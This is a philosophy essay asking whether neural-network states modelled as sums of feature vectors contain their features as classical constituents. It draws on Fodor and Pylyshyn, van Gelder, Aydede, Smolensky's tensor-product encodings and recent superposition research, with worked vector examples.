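# Does a sum of feature vectors contain its features as classical constituents?

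## Classical constituents, state vectors and the question that joins them

A representation has classical constituents when some of its parts are themselves representations and are present whenever it is. A written sentence, for example, has its words as classical constituents. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed about whether thoughts have classical constituents too, and whether a neural network, whose internal state at any moment is a list of numbers, could have representations that do. Many researchers now describe a network's state as a sum of vectors, each standing for one feature of the input, such as redness or squareness. If they are right, the features look much like parts of the state, but it is a further question whether they are parts in the way that words are parts of a sentence.

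### Words in a sentence

Philosophers call a repeatable symbol a type and each physical occurrence of it a token. If someone writes "John loves Mary" twice on a page, the page contains one sentence type and two tokens of it. Words have types and tokens too. Each token of the sentence includes a token of "John", a token of "loves" and a token of "Mary", which are patches of ink that a reader can point to.

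The constituents of a sentence are the parts that have an interpretation of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example "John ran and Mary jumped". "John ran" is a constituent of this sentence. "Ran and Mary" is also a part of it, but is not a constituent because it has no interpretation of its own.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied this picture to the mind. On his view, a thought is a token of a mental sentence, and these tokens are mental events, presumably in the brain. When someone intends to do P and Q, the token has a part of the same type that would occur if the person intended only P. This is a claim about the mental state and not just its content. The proposition "it is cold and it is raining" is complex, but the brain state of a person who believes it need not have one part for the cold and another for the rain.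 Fodor thought that it does have such parts, and in 1990 he and Brian McLaughlin stated an explicit criterion, on which a classical constituent occurs as a token every time the whole does.

### Two conditions on a classical system

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) made constituents a problem for neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They criticised connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units that pass activation to one another along weighted connections. They called the rival view Classical, because it descends from the machines of Turing and von Neumann, and defined it by two conditions.

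One condition is that representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are atomic, while others are molecular, meaning they have constituents. The content of a molecular representation depends on what its constituents mean and how they are combined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a street light, which has three atomic representations and no molecular ones. Propositional logic has atomic representations such as A, B and C, and infinitely many molecular ones such as (A & B) v C.

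The other condition is that processes are causally sensitive to this structure, meaning that an operation applies to a representation because of its form. For example, a rule that takes anything of the form P & Q and yields P will turn A & B into A, and (A v B v C) & (D v E v F) into A v B v C.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the contrast with two toy machines that both infer A from A & B. Whenever a string of the form P & Q appears on the Classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The token of "A & B" that triggers this contains a token of "A". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A & B" and a node labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The label "A & B" contains the label "A", but neither node contains the other. Swapping the labels would not affect how the network runs, whereas swapping the symbols on the tape would change the Classical machine's behaviour.

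The two conditions are meant as literal constraints on physical systems. The relation between a symbol and its parts must correspond to some physical relation among brain states, and these states and relations must cause the behaviour. A footnote states this mathematically. A function F maps expressions to physical states. F is given for atomic expressions, and for complex ones it follows a rule of the form F[P & Q] = R(F[P], F[Q]), where R specifies a physical relation between the state for P and the state for Q. The same relation applies at every level, so (A & B) & C requires applying R twice.

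On this account, spreading a representation over many units does not give a network constituents. Units are parts of a pattern of activity, but a unit whose activity has no meaning of its own is no more a constituent than "ran and Mary" is. Fodor and Pylyshyn also denied that a network gets constituents by encoding the concept CUP as a pattern over smaller features, one of which means "has a handle". They replied that the feature is related to CUP only by definition, and that "unmarried man" may define "bachelor" without being part of the word. This answers anyone who infers parts from definitions, but it is less clear that it rules out constituents in a network whose state is, arithmetically, a sum with a has-a-handle vector among its terms.

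### Systematicity and the dilemma

The main reason for wanting constituents is systematicity, which means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its recombinations. A traveller with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But no native speaker understands "John loves the girl" and is baffled by "the girl loves John". Constituent structure explains this: if the sentence consists of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then anyone who can form one sentence can form the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic in the same way and so must have constituents too. They also bet, without offering much evidence, that animals are systematic, and that no ordinary creature could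 learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the reverse.

The pattern of abilities needs explaining, and a system can show that pattern without containing the explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store them as a list of four unanalysed items, which may be the most efficient choice for such a small language. But if every speaker has all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why no speaker has only three, whereas analysing the sentences into two names and a relation does.

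A larger language makes a test possible. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, retell a case from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates yield a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the names, the predicates and a way of combining them, while another might know a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. Both understand the same hundred sentences, but when somebody introduces a new name, z, in the sentence Fz, the speaker who knows the parts should understand Gz and Hz at once.

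Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that symbolic systems are systematic only by default, which weakens the argument. A designer could write a grammar in which a may fill only the first place of a relation and b and c only the later places. The system would then have constituents but lack the expected recombinations. Such a grammar is more complicated and looks contrived, but it is possible. So a system can have constituents without being systematic, and the list of four sentences shows that the reverse is also possible. Finding out whether a network's states have constituents therefore requires examining the states themselves.

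That is also why better performance has not ended the dispute. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni offered a method of training a network on many small artificial languages as an answer to the challenge. In 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the trained network did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training data, and that it was unsystematic even on many problems of the kind it was trained on. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise holds that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one training method on one artificial task, so their results are little evidence about large language models. A more important objection for constituents is that Lake and Baroni measured behaviour, when the original demand was for an explanation.

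Fodor and Pylyshyn end by listing four options for connectionists. Connectionists could insist on unstructured representations. They could accept structured representations but keep purely associative processes, though one could reply that a theorist who accepts structure may as well use it. They could present networks as an account of how brains implement a Classical system. Or they could settle for modelling a few mental processes, probably statistical ones.

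This leaves a connectionist who wants a general theory of the mind with a dilemma. If the network's representations have no constituent structure, the theory does not explain systematicity. If they have such structure and the network's processes are sensitive to it, the network merely implements a Classical architecture, though the word "merely" is contentious. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a VAX, a computer of the period, is also a network of threshold-like elements through which excitation spreads, yet it is a von Neumann machine at the level where it processes representations.

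Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, tried to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to connectionism by building vector encodings with an analogue of constituent structure. Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that this analogue is not real constituent structure. Sums of feature vectors raise the same issue in a simpler form.

### States as sums of features

A state vector is the list of activation values of a set of units at one moment. Two units with activations 0.5 and 0.9 give the vector (0.5, 0.9), a point in a plane, and a thousand units give a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The list contains no markers that separate one representation from another.

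The current way of finding representations in such lists owes much to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard. It separates two properties that a network's representations might have. Decomposability means that one can describe them in terms of features that are understandable independently, so that what one feature means does not depend on the values of the others. Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Put together, they say that the state x has the form

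x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

where w₁ is the fixed direction for feature 1, z₁ is the strength with which that feature is active, and so on. The sum is sparse when most of the strengths are zero, which is plausible for many features. Most words in a text, for instance, have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

"Linear" describes only the step from features to activations. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three and tentatively prefer the one on which features are properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a single unit to. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The claim that a state "is" a particular sum is therefore somewhat indeterminate.

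Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report some direct evidence of addition in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the network's state vectors for the first two pictures closely approximated its state vector for the third. Across ten further examples, the match was well above the baseline, whereas adding the images' raw pixels produced no such effect. The evidence is limited because the sample is small and the match is only approximate.

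The word "superposition" has two senses in this literature. Klindt and colleagues quote Smolensky's 1990 definition, under which a representation is superpositional if the vector for a conjunction is the sum of the vectors for the conjuncts. This is additive superposition, and it requires only that several vectors share the same units. For example, if RED is (1, 0) and SQUARE is (0, 1), then a red square is (1, 1), and each unit still represents only one feature.

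Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" in a stronger sense, for a representation with more features than dimensions (overcomplete superposition). They test for this formally by making the feature directions the columns of a matrix W and checking whether WᵀW, the table of dot products between directions, has an inverse. It never does when there are more directions than dimensions, because the directions cannot all be linearly independent.

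In overcomplete superposition, the feature directions overlap, so activity in one feature looks like slight activity in others, an error known as interference. Sparsity reduces interference because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks.

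### Three directions in a plane

A smaller example is enough to pose the problem about constituents. Take a network with two units and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

- RED: a = (1, 0)
- SQUARE: b = (−1/2, √3/2)
- LARGE: c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues give an equilateral triangle as the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. The triangle is also overcomplete by their test. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so every row of WᵀW sums to zero and the matrix has no inverse.

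Now let the input be a small red square. RED and SQUARE are active with strength 1 and LARGE with strength 0, and the state is

a + b = (1/2, √3/2), or about (0.5, 0.87).

If someone had written "red square" on a card instead, the card would contain a token of each word. The network has two activation levels, which are parts of its state but not constituents, because neither means anything by itself. The vectors a and b do have meanings, but it is hard to say where they are in the state. The first unit's activation is 0.5, whereas RED alone would produce 1 and SQUARE alone would produce −0.5.

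In the rule F[P & Q] = R(F[P], F[Q]), R is supposed to specify a physical relation between two states, but at this moment the units are in only one. Vector addition doesn't satisfy this requirement just by being a uniform way of getting from a and b to a + b. The question remains whether that one state contains a token of RED and a token of SQUARE.

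## What it means for a complex representation to token its parts

According to Fodor and McLaughlin, one expression type is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede 1997, *Language of Thought*). Anyone who writes "red square", for example, tokens "red". The criterion covers every occurrence, so if some inscriptions of "red square" lacked the word "red", then "red" would not be a constituent of that expression.

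The words "only if" make this a necessary condition, and it doesn't require a constituent to be a part of the complex representation. If a clerk rings a bell to mean "done" each time he writes "red square", the signal occurs whenever the phrase does, but it isn't part of the phrase. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already supplied the missing requirement in 1988, in a passage van Gelder quotes in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989). They wrote that in a Classical machine, tokens of "A&B" "literally contain, as proper parts" tokens of "A". A proper part is any part other than the whole.

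Even a part that is always present may not be a constituent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed in 2015 that pictures have parts but no constituents, and used this against the theory that people think in mental images. A photograph of a horse shows why someone might say this. One region depicts the head, and every print includes that region. But other regions depict half the head, or the head and some sky, and there is no reason to treat one way of dividing the photograph as giving its constituents rather than another. A sentence does have a privileged division, given by its grammar. For features to be constituents of a state vector, something must likewise privilege the division into features over the endless other ways of dividing the vector.

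### Concatenation and Gödel numbers

In van Gelder's account, a compositional scheme of representation has primitive types, expression types and rules about which types are constituents of which. These rules don't determine what a token looks like, so the scheme also needs samples of its primitives and a way of combining them.

In a concatenative scheme, every token of a complex expression contains a token of each constituent, meaning that some part or feature of the expression meets the identity criteria for that constituent. Van Gelder contrasts this with functional compositionality, which requires only general, effective and reliable processes for building expressions from their constituents and taking them apart. A scheme can have such processes even if its complex expressions don't contain tokens of their constituents.

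Aydede's definition is close to van Gelder's. He calls a mode of combination concatenative if and only if, whenever a complex symbol occurs, some "quasi-physical aspects or features of the token" satisfy the criteria for typing all its constituents. He takes this to be what Fodor and McLaughlin meant by a Classical constituent. "Quasi-physical" allows for properties such as shape, which ink, sand and wax can share. The constituents need not be adjacent. A conventional computer can scatter an expression across many registers and link them with pointers, and Aydede counts this as concatenative because the registers hold tokens of the constituents.

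Both philosophers use Gödel numbering, a method of encoding logical formulas as whole numbers, to show what a non-concatenative scheme is like. In van Gelder's example, the negation sign "~" has the number 3 and the sentence letter "P" has the number 5. To encode "~P", one raises the first prime number, 2, to the power 3, raises the next prime, 3, to the power 5, and multiplies the results:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

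Decoding reverses these steps. Halving 1944 three times gives 243, which is odd, so the first symbol is number 3, the negation sign. The remaining 243 can be divided by 3 five times, so the second symbol is number 5, the letter P. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so decoding always recovers the original symbols.

People could write these numerals instead of formulas. By the grammar of their language, 1944 would have 3 and 5 as constituents, but the ink on the page would contain neither. Van Gelder points out that a written 5 has a flat top and that nothing in 1944 does. The numeral does contain the digits 1, 9 and 4, but these belong to the rules for writing numbers and play no part in the grammar of the formulas. Someone gifted at arithmetic might see 1944 and immediately think of 5. Van Gelder replies that this would produce a new token of 5, in the person's mind or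 elsewhere, without changing the shape of the original numeral.

Aydede adds that a Gödel numeral can contain its constituents by accident. For instance, if the negation sign had the number 2 and P had the number 1, "~P" would be 2² × 3¹ = 12, and every token of "12" contains a 1 and a 2. These digits meet Fodor and McLaughlin's condition and are also proper parts of the numeral. But the scheme combines symbols by multiplying powers of primes, which usually doesn't preserve their digits. The digits reappear here only because of how base ten works. Whether a code has Classical constituents therefore depends on how it combines symbols in general. For the same reason, finding a feature's pattern intact in one network state does little to show that the network's representations have Classical constituents.

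Some neural networks also combine representations without preserving them. Aydede describes one such network, Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory. To encode "A & B", one feeds vectors for "A", "&" and "B" into three pools of input units. Activity passes through a hidden layer, and training continues until the output units reproduce all three vectors. The pattern on the hidden layer, a third the size of the input, then represents the whole conjunction. The second half of the network can turn this pattern back into the three vectors, and one can also feed it in again as a conjunct in a longer conjunction. Van Gelder says that careful analysis of Pollack's hidden patterns reveals no features that could count as tokens of the original elements, so the patterns are only functionally compositional.

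### Looking for RED and SQUARE in a sum

A sum of feature vectors is harder to classify than 1944 because addition mixes its inputs, unlike writing, but less thoroughly than multiplying powers of primes does. Whether the sum contains its features depends on whether that means having them as spatial parts, having them as physical aspects, or allowing someone to recover them.

If a token must be a spatial part, each feature needs its own unit or group of units. Suppose RED is (1, 0) and SQUARE is (0, 1). The first unit's having the value 1 can then count as a token of RED, whatever the second unit's value, and that token takes up part of the network much as a word takes up part of a line.

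This no longer holds once features share units. In the triangular example, no single unit has a value that marks SQUARE whenever it is active. The state for a small red square is about (0.5, 0.87), so the second unit has the same value as it does for SQUARE alone. But when the square is large and not red, the state is (−1, 0), and the second unit is at zero even though SQUARE is active. The match in the first case is an accident, like the digits in 12, so the second unit's value there is not a token of SQUARE.

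Aydede's definition is broader, because it mentions aspects and features of a token as well as parts. The obvious candidate for such an aspect or feature is a projection, which measures how far a state extends along a given direction. When the direction has length 1, one finds the projection by multiplying the state and the direction coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Suppose RED is (0.6, 0.8) and SQUARE is (−0.8, 0.6), which are at right angles. Their sum is (−0.2, 1.4), and neither unit has the value it has for RED alone or SQUARE alone. But the projection on RED is (0.6 × −0.2) + (0.8 × 1.4) = 1, as it is for RED alone. The projection on SQUARE is also 1. Making SQUARE stronger or weaker would leave the projection on RED unchanged.

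RED thus corresponds to something real about the state, much as a boat heading north-east has an eastward speed although no part of the boat is going due east. But can a large projection on RED be the criterion for being a token of RED? Aydede allows such a criterion to be a list of different and even arbitrary conditions, provided that people or machines can apply it reliably and get a definite result. A threshold of 0.5 would work if features were always either fully on or fully off. If their strengths vary continuously, a state with RED at 0.5 lies on the boundary, and the slightest disturbance can change its type.

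A more serious difficulty comes from Aydede's rule that no token can belong to more than one type. The state (−0.2, 1.4) has a projection of 1 on both the RED and SQUARE directions. If a large projection on a feature's direction is enough to make a state a token of that feature, this state is a token of both RED and SQUARE. Writing avoids the problem because the ink that spells "red" is a different token from the ink that spells "square", and the whole phrase is a token of neither word.

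One could tighten the criterion to require that a token of RED have a projection of 1 on RED and 0 on SQUARE. This distinguishes the types, but the state for a red square then fails the criterion for RED, which it was supposed to satisfy.

A better response identifies the token of RED with only the state's component along the RED direction, and the token of SQUARE with a different component, so that each token belongs to one type. Aydede's wording seems to permit this, since it lets an aspect of the complex token satisfy the criterion. However, he also says that tokens are physical particulars located in space and time. The two components occupy the same units at the same moment, and it is debatable whether they are two particulars or one particular described in two ways. It is therefore reasonably plausible that a sum of perpendicular features tokens them under Aydede's definition, but much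 less plausible under Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement of proper parts.

In overcomplete superposition, even the fair claim is hard to defend. The triangular state for a small red square has projections of 0.5 on RED, 0.5 on SQUARE and −1 on LARGE. Its component along RED is only half the RED vector that was added, and its largest component in magnitude lies along LARGE, which contributed nothing. One could still count any projection above 0.25 as a token. This rule correctly identifies the active features if every feature is fully on or off and no more than two are on together. But if all three are on, the vectors cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as when none is on. The state for a large red square would then contain no token of RED. Since Fodor and McLaughlin require a constituent to occur *whenever* the complex expression does, the claim that RED is a constituent depends on restricting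 which features can be on together, and addition itself doesn't impose that restriction.

Recoverability is easier to achieve than tokening. With at most two of its three features on, the triangular network has seven possible states: one with no features, three with a single feature and three with a pair. Each state is a different point in the plane, so a table with seven entries could decode them. But recoverability isn't enough for tokening. We can recover 3 and 5 from 1944 by factoring it as 2³ × 3⁵ and reading off the exponents, but 1944 doesn't contain them as constituents. Van Gelder puts the distinction this way for the connectionist: "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

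A plain sum also encodes less structure than a formula does. Aydede lists conditions that any notation for propositional logic must meet. Different inputs must give different outputs, different operations must give different outputs even from the same inputs, and some procedure must recover both the inputs and the operation. If addition is the only operation, "red and square" and "red or square" are both encoded as a + b. Addition also loses grouping, because (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). A plain sum is therefore at best a functionally compositional code for collections of features, and encoding formulas requires more than addition.

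### Whether a classical system needs tokens

Aydede thinks that tokening the constituents was never essential to the language of thought. On his view, a sum of feature vectors could therefore be a classical representation even if it does not token its features. He starts from Fodor and Pylyshyn's own two conditions on a classical system, neither of which mentions concatenation. The first is that its representations have combinatorial structure, and the second is that its processes are sensitive to that structure.

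Propositional logic is an example. A logician can describe it by specifying atomic sentences and operations that turn sentences into negations, conjunctions and disjunctions, without saying what any of these look like. The logician can treat each operation as a black box that takes in sentences and outputs another sentence. Any notation that satisfies the conditions on inputs, outputs and recovery is then a notation for the logic. Ordinary formulas satisfy them, and so do Gödel numerals. Aydede concludes that if the formulas have syntactic structure, the numerals do too, and that restricting syntactic structure to concatenative notations begs the question.

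Aydede makes a similar argument about processes. Consider the rule that derives B from "A or B" and "not A". To follow it, a mechanism has to register that one sentence is a disjunction and that the other negates one of its disjuncts. The physical tokens must therefore carry information about their logical form and the identity of their constituents. Keeping a token of every constituent is a safe way to do this, but Aydede argues that any physical properties would serve, as long as they carry the information and drive the process. In a network, these might be the activation values that determine a vector's position in the state space. He takes an experiment by David Chalmers as a sign that this can work on a small scale.

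Aydede finds it hard to see how a vector could keep track of all its constituents as expressions grow longer and more varied, and he says he does not know whether the problem can be solved. If it can, he concludes, the resulting networks will be a new kind of language-of-thought model, because explaining systematicity and the other phenomena that led people to posit a language of thought requires only the two conditions.

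Van Gelder drew the opposite conclusion from much the same distinction. He thinks that treating concatenation as a detail of implementation gives up something classicists always insisted on. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, defined a symbol structure as a set of symbol tokens in some physical relation, such as being next to one another. Van Gelder observes that the tokens must be present whenever they stand in such a relation, so it is not enough that further processing could extract them later.

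The classical explanation of behaviour also appeals to what these tokens cause, so a theorist who rejects them needs a different explanation. Van Gelder therefore sees a network with only functional compositionality as a rival to classicism. In the 1990 paper that Aydede quotes, van Gelder describes the contrast as one between "two very different ways of implementing compositional structure".

Van Gelder seems right about what Fodor and Pylyshyn said, since they talk about proper parts and physical relations between brain states. Aydede is more persuasive about what their arguments support. Systematicity is evidence for some kind of combinatorial code, but it hardly shows that the code physically contains its parts the way a written sentence contains its words. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* defends a third position, that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but their conclusion survives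 the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

The dispute is partly about the word "classical". Aydede and van Gelder agree that a Gödel numeral does not, in general, contain its constituents. They could also agree on whether a sum of feature vectors contains its features and still disagree on whether to call the sum classical.

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, an essay in circulation since early 2025, Piccinini instead calls a language-of-thought hypothesis Classical if the representations and computations it posits are digital, and Nonclassical if they are not. Such a hypothesis, in his sense, holds that some cognitive states represent in a language-like way and that the brain processes them by computation. A digit is a discrete state of one of finitely many types. It does not come in degrees, and a system can string digits together in a definite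 order. Piccinini argues that language itself does not require digits, since people can write it in cursive.

Piccinini thinks neuroscience rules out the Classical version of the language of thought. The properties of nerve impulses that matter to brain function are their frequency and timing, and both vary by degrees. Impulses from different neurons also don't line up precisely enough to form strings. Digital computers need exact clocks, carefully placed components and elaborate control systems to make physical states behave as digits, and Piccinini sees no evidence of anything similar in brains. He accepts that some neural representations, such as those involved in inner speech, mirror part of the structure of natural language. He therefore favours a Nonclassical language of thought, though he does not offer a detailed model.

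Two reviewers objected that graded neural activity might realise a digital system at a higher level, as one computer can simulate another. Piccinini replies that such virtual machines need digital memory, addresses and separate processors, which is the architecture in dispute. This answers the comparison with computers, but it may not answer the more modest suggestion that patterns of activity could serve as discrete symbols without those components. He grants that neural representations can cluster into categories, but insists that they remain graded and that the brain does not process them by digital operations.

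Piccinini also gives four reasons for calling large language models Nonclassical. They encode information as values on continuous scales. They compress statistical patterns at many levels of language instead of explicitly encoding syntax. Their operations, such as matrix multiplication, are nondigital. They learn by association, without testing explicit hypotheses. Only the claim about syntax bears directly on constituents, and it can be challenged because some features in a model's state might stand for grammatical categories.

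If feature strengths vary continuously, a sum could token all its features and still not be Classical in Piccinini's sense. It would not automatically qualify as a Nonclassical language of thought either, because he requires at least that constituents play the roles of subject and predicate and combine into something equivalent to a sentence. RED and SQUARE are both properties, and adding them does not make either one the subject.

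Other recent work on language models has focused on what the models can do. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for systematic representations, whereas current benchmarks and models mostly concern systematic behaviour. Raphaël Millière uses behavioural evidence to attack the classicists' dilemma, which Millière and Buckner, in *The AI Compositionality Debate*, treat as part of a long-standing critique of connectionism. In a talk abstract published by the Australian National University, Millière calls the dilemma a false dichotomy because modern networks can generalise compositionally without discrete constituents or explicit symbolic rules built into their architecture. If so, designers need not build constituents in. But training might still produce them, and the tokening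 criterion applies to a trained network's states regardless of how they arose. Millière and a colleague (2026), in a survey, trace the wider disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

Fodor and McLaughlin had a reason for insisting on tokens that does not depend on the definition of "classical". As Aydede reads them, they worried mainly that an untokened constituent cannot cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to it. They directed this argument at Smolensky, whose encodings are also sums of vectors.

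## The 1990 argument that vector encodings do not token constituents

Fodor and McLaughlin published their reply to Smolensky in 1990, and it appeared again in 1991 as *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They challenge connectionists to explain why mental capacities come in systematic groups without assuming that mental processes are causally sensitive to the constituents of mental representations.

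Smolensky had made two proposals. In one, a constituent is what remains after subtracting one vector from another. In the other, a network multiplies vectors and adds the products. The objection that vectors don't token their constituents is much stronger against the products, so it matters which proposal a sum of feature vectors resembles.

### Coffee by subtraction

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky took the numbers in a network to stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. His coffee example, which Eric Lormand discusses in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, applies this idea to constituents. Smolensky subtracts the network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup with coffee and asks whether the remainder represents coffee.

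A simplified version has six units, standing for an upright container, a handle, hot liquid, a burnt smell, liquid touching porcelain, and granules. The subtraction is then

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0).

For a can of ground coffee, the same procedure gives

(1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1).

The two remainders have only the burnt smell in common. Smolensky's other cases differ even more. Subtracting the tree from a tree with coffee leaves brown beans hanging in mid-air, and subtracting the man from a man with coffee leaves a cup with coffee in it. He concluded that each remainder represents coffee in a particular context, and that the remainders share only a family resemblance. By contrast, the formulas with(cup, coffee) and with(can, coffee) contain the same symbol for coffee. Smolensky therefore said that his patterns have only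 approximate compositional structure and do not implement a language of thought.

Lormand replies that Smolensky has misdescribed what the patterns mean. If activity in one unit means that there is an upright container, and activity in another means that there is hot liquid, then activity in both should mean that there is an upright container and hot liquid. The first remainder above then means hot, burnt-smelling liquid touching porcelain, whatever the context. The network's behaviour fits this reading, because its pattern for a cup with coffee would not respond to a cup of coffee beans. To represent the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, the network would need something more, perhaps an ordinary, context-independent symbol for coffee. The remainder does mean coffee on a looser standard of meaning, but by that standard the English phrase "hot brown liquid" is also a context-dependent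 representation of coffee, and Smolensky's contrast with language disappears.

This reply seems right, and it makes the example count against Smolensky. Each of the fine-grained features has its own unit, so its token takes up part of the network, and Lormand counts the whole pattern as a concatenation of symbols. He also avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a feature such as "has a handle" is related to CUP only by definition. On his reading, the pattern means a conjunction of features, not CUP, and the symbol for each feature is part of the pattern.

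The subtraction itself proves very little, because one can subtract any vector from any other of the same length. For example, subtracting the can of coffee from the cup with coffee gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, −1), which probably doesn't represent anything. The coffee remainder is more likely to represent something because each of its active units has a meaning by itself, but this stops being true once features share units.

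### The argument about products

Smolensky's other proposal, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represents structures such as sentences. It pairs a vector for a filler, such as Jack, with a vector for a role, such as subject, by multiplying each number in one by each number in the other. The state for "Jack loves Jill" is the sum of three of these products, one each for Jack as subject, loving as verb and Jill as object.

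Fodor and McLaughlin's case against such encodings can be set out in seven steps:

1. When a network tokens a complex vector, it does not thereby token the vectors that went into it.
2. A representation with no token present cannot cause anything.
3. So the component vectors do not cause what the network does with the complex vector.
4. A process is sensitive to constituent structure only if the constituents help to cause its results.
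5. So the network's processes are not sensitive to constituent structure.
6. Only processes that are sensitive to constituent structure can explain systematicity.
7. So these vector encodings do not explain systematicity.

Fodor and McLaughlin write that "Classical constituents can't be just imaginary", because a Classical system has to token the constituents of whatever it tokens. They think the components of a vector can be imaginary. Hadley (1996) quotes this passage in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*.

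A vector may carry information about an imaginary constituent, so it could represent the structure of "Jack loves Jill" without having that structure. Fodor and McLaughlin object that representing a structure is not enough. On their view, a process that takes the vector as input has only the vector to work with, like a printer who has only the title "the Lord's Prayer" and so cannot set the prayer in type.

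The printer may be a poor analogy for a network. A reader who has learned the prayer responds to its title in a way that depends on its sentences. A network's weights might similarly make its response to a vector depend on the structure the vector represents. The two sides disagree about whether this counts as sensitivity to constituent structure, and the fourth step assumes an answer.

### Where a plain sum differs

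Smolensky's encoding both multiplies and adds. A sum of feature vectors only adds, and this affects how well the first step applies to it.

Suppose the vector for Jack is (1, 1, 0) and the vector for the subject role is (2, 1). Their product is (2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0). The Jack vector is a state of three units and the product is a state of six, so the Jack vector is not a possible state of the units that hold the product. It would therefore be surprising if the product contained a token of the Jack vector. The network then adds the products for loving and Jill, which are also vectors of six numbers. So even if the sum contained a token of Jack-as-subject, it might not contain a token of Jack.

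In a plain sum, the units that hold RED + SQUARE could also hold RED alone. If the two feature directions are perpendicular, a defender of constituents can also propose the projection onto RED as RED's token, but there is no equally simple candidate for Jack in the product. The first step of the argument is therefore much less secure for plain sums than for products.

The 1990 argument regains some of its force in overcomplete superposition, because the features interfere with one another. Its later steps do not depend on how the network built the vector, so if a sum does not token its features, the argument that those features cannot be causes applies to the sum just as it does to Smolensky's tensor products.

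### Accepting that the components are not tokened

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, accepts the first step because a connectionist who attacks it risks the other horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, on which the network merely implements a Classical system. He reserves the word "constituent" for Classical systems and calls the vectors in Smolensky's encoding "components".

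Guarini then denies that structure-sensitive processing requires constituents. From the state for "Jack loves Jill", Smolensky's network can produce the vector for Jack when given the vector for the subject role, and the subject role when given the vector for Jack. This processing depends on how the components were combined, although no component is present as a token in the state. Guarini concludes that the network does not implement a Classical machine, because its causal steps do not match those by which a Classical machine takes a sentence apart.

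This shows that a network can get the right answers from an encoding without constituents. It is less clear that this answers the worry about causes, because Guarini does not say how the component for Jack contributes to the answer if only the whole vector is present. Hadley argues that atomic constituents causally determine the mathematical properties of a complex vector, and that those properties can then produce systematic behaviour. In this case, the vector for Jack was present when the network built the state and affected the state that resulted.

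Hadley's suggestion weakens the inference from the second step to the third, since something can have effects after it has gone. A deer that has left the valley can still guide a tracker through its footprints. But this kind of causation isn't enough to make something a constituent. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 helped determine the Gödel numeral 1944, which doesn't contain them.

Guarini also argues, following Smolensky, that networks, unlike Classical systems, have a split level. In a Classical system, the representations and the rules for transforming them completely and exactly determine what the system will do. In a nonlinear network with distributed representations, only the equations for individual units do this, and a description in terms of representations is approximate. Since one system implements another only if the higher-level account is complete, such a network does not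 implement a Classical system.

Fodor and McLaughlin replied that a lower-level description can always be more precise without discrediting the higher-level one. Chemistry, for example, remains legitimate even if quantum mechanics is more exact. Guarini agrees about chemistry but thinks they have missed the point. If the neurons never malfunctioned, a Classical system running on them would follow its symbolic rules exactly, but a split-level system would still depart from any rules stated over its representations, so faulty hardware does not explain the imprecision.

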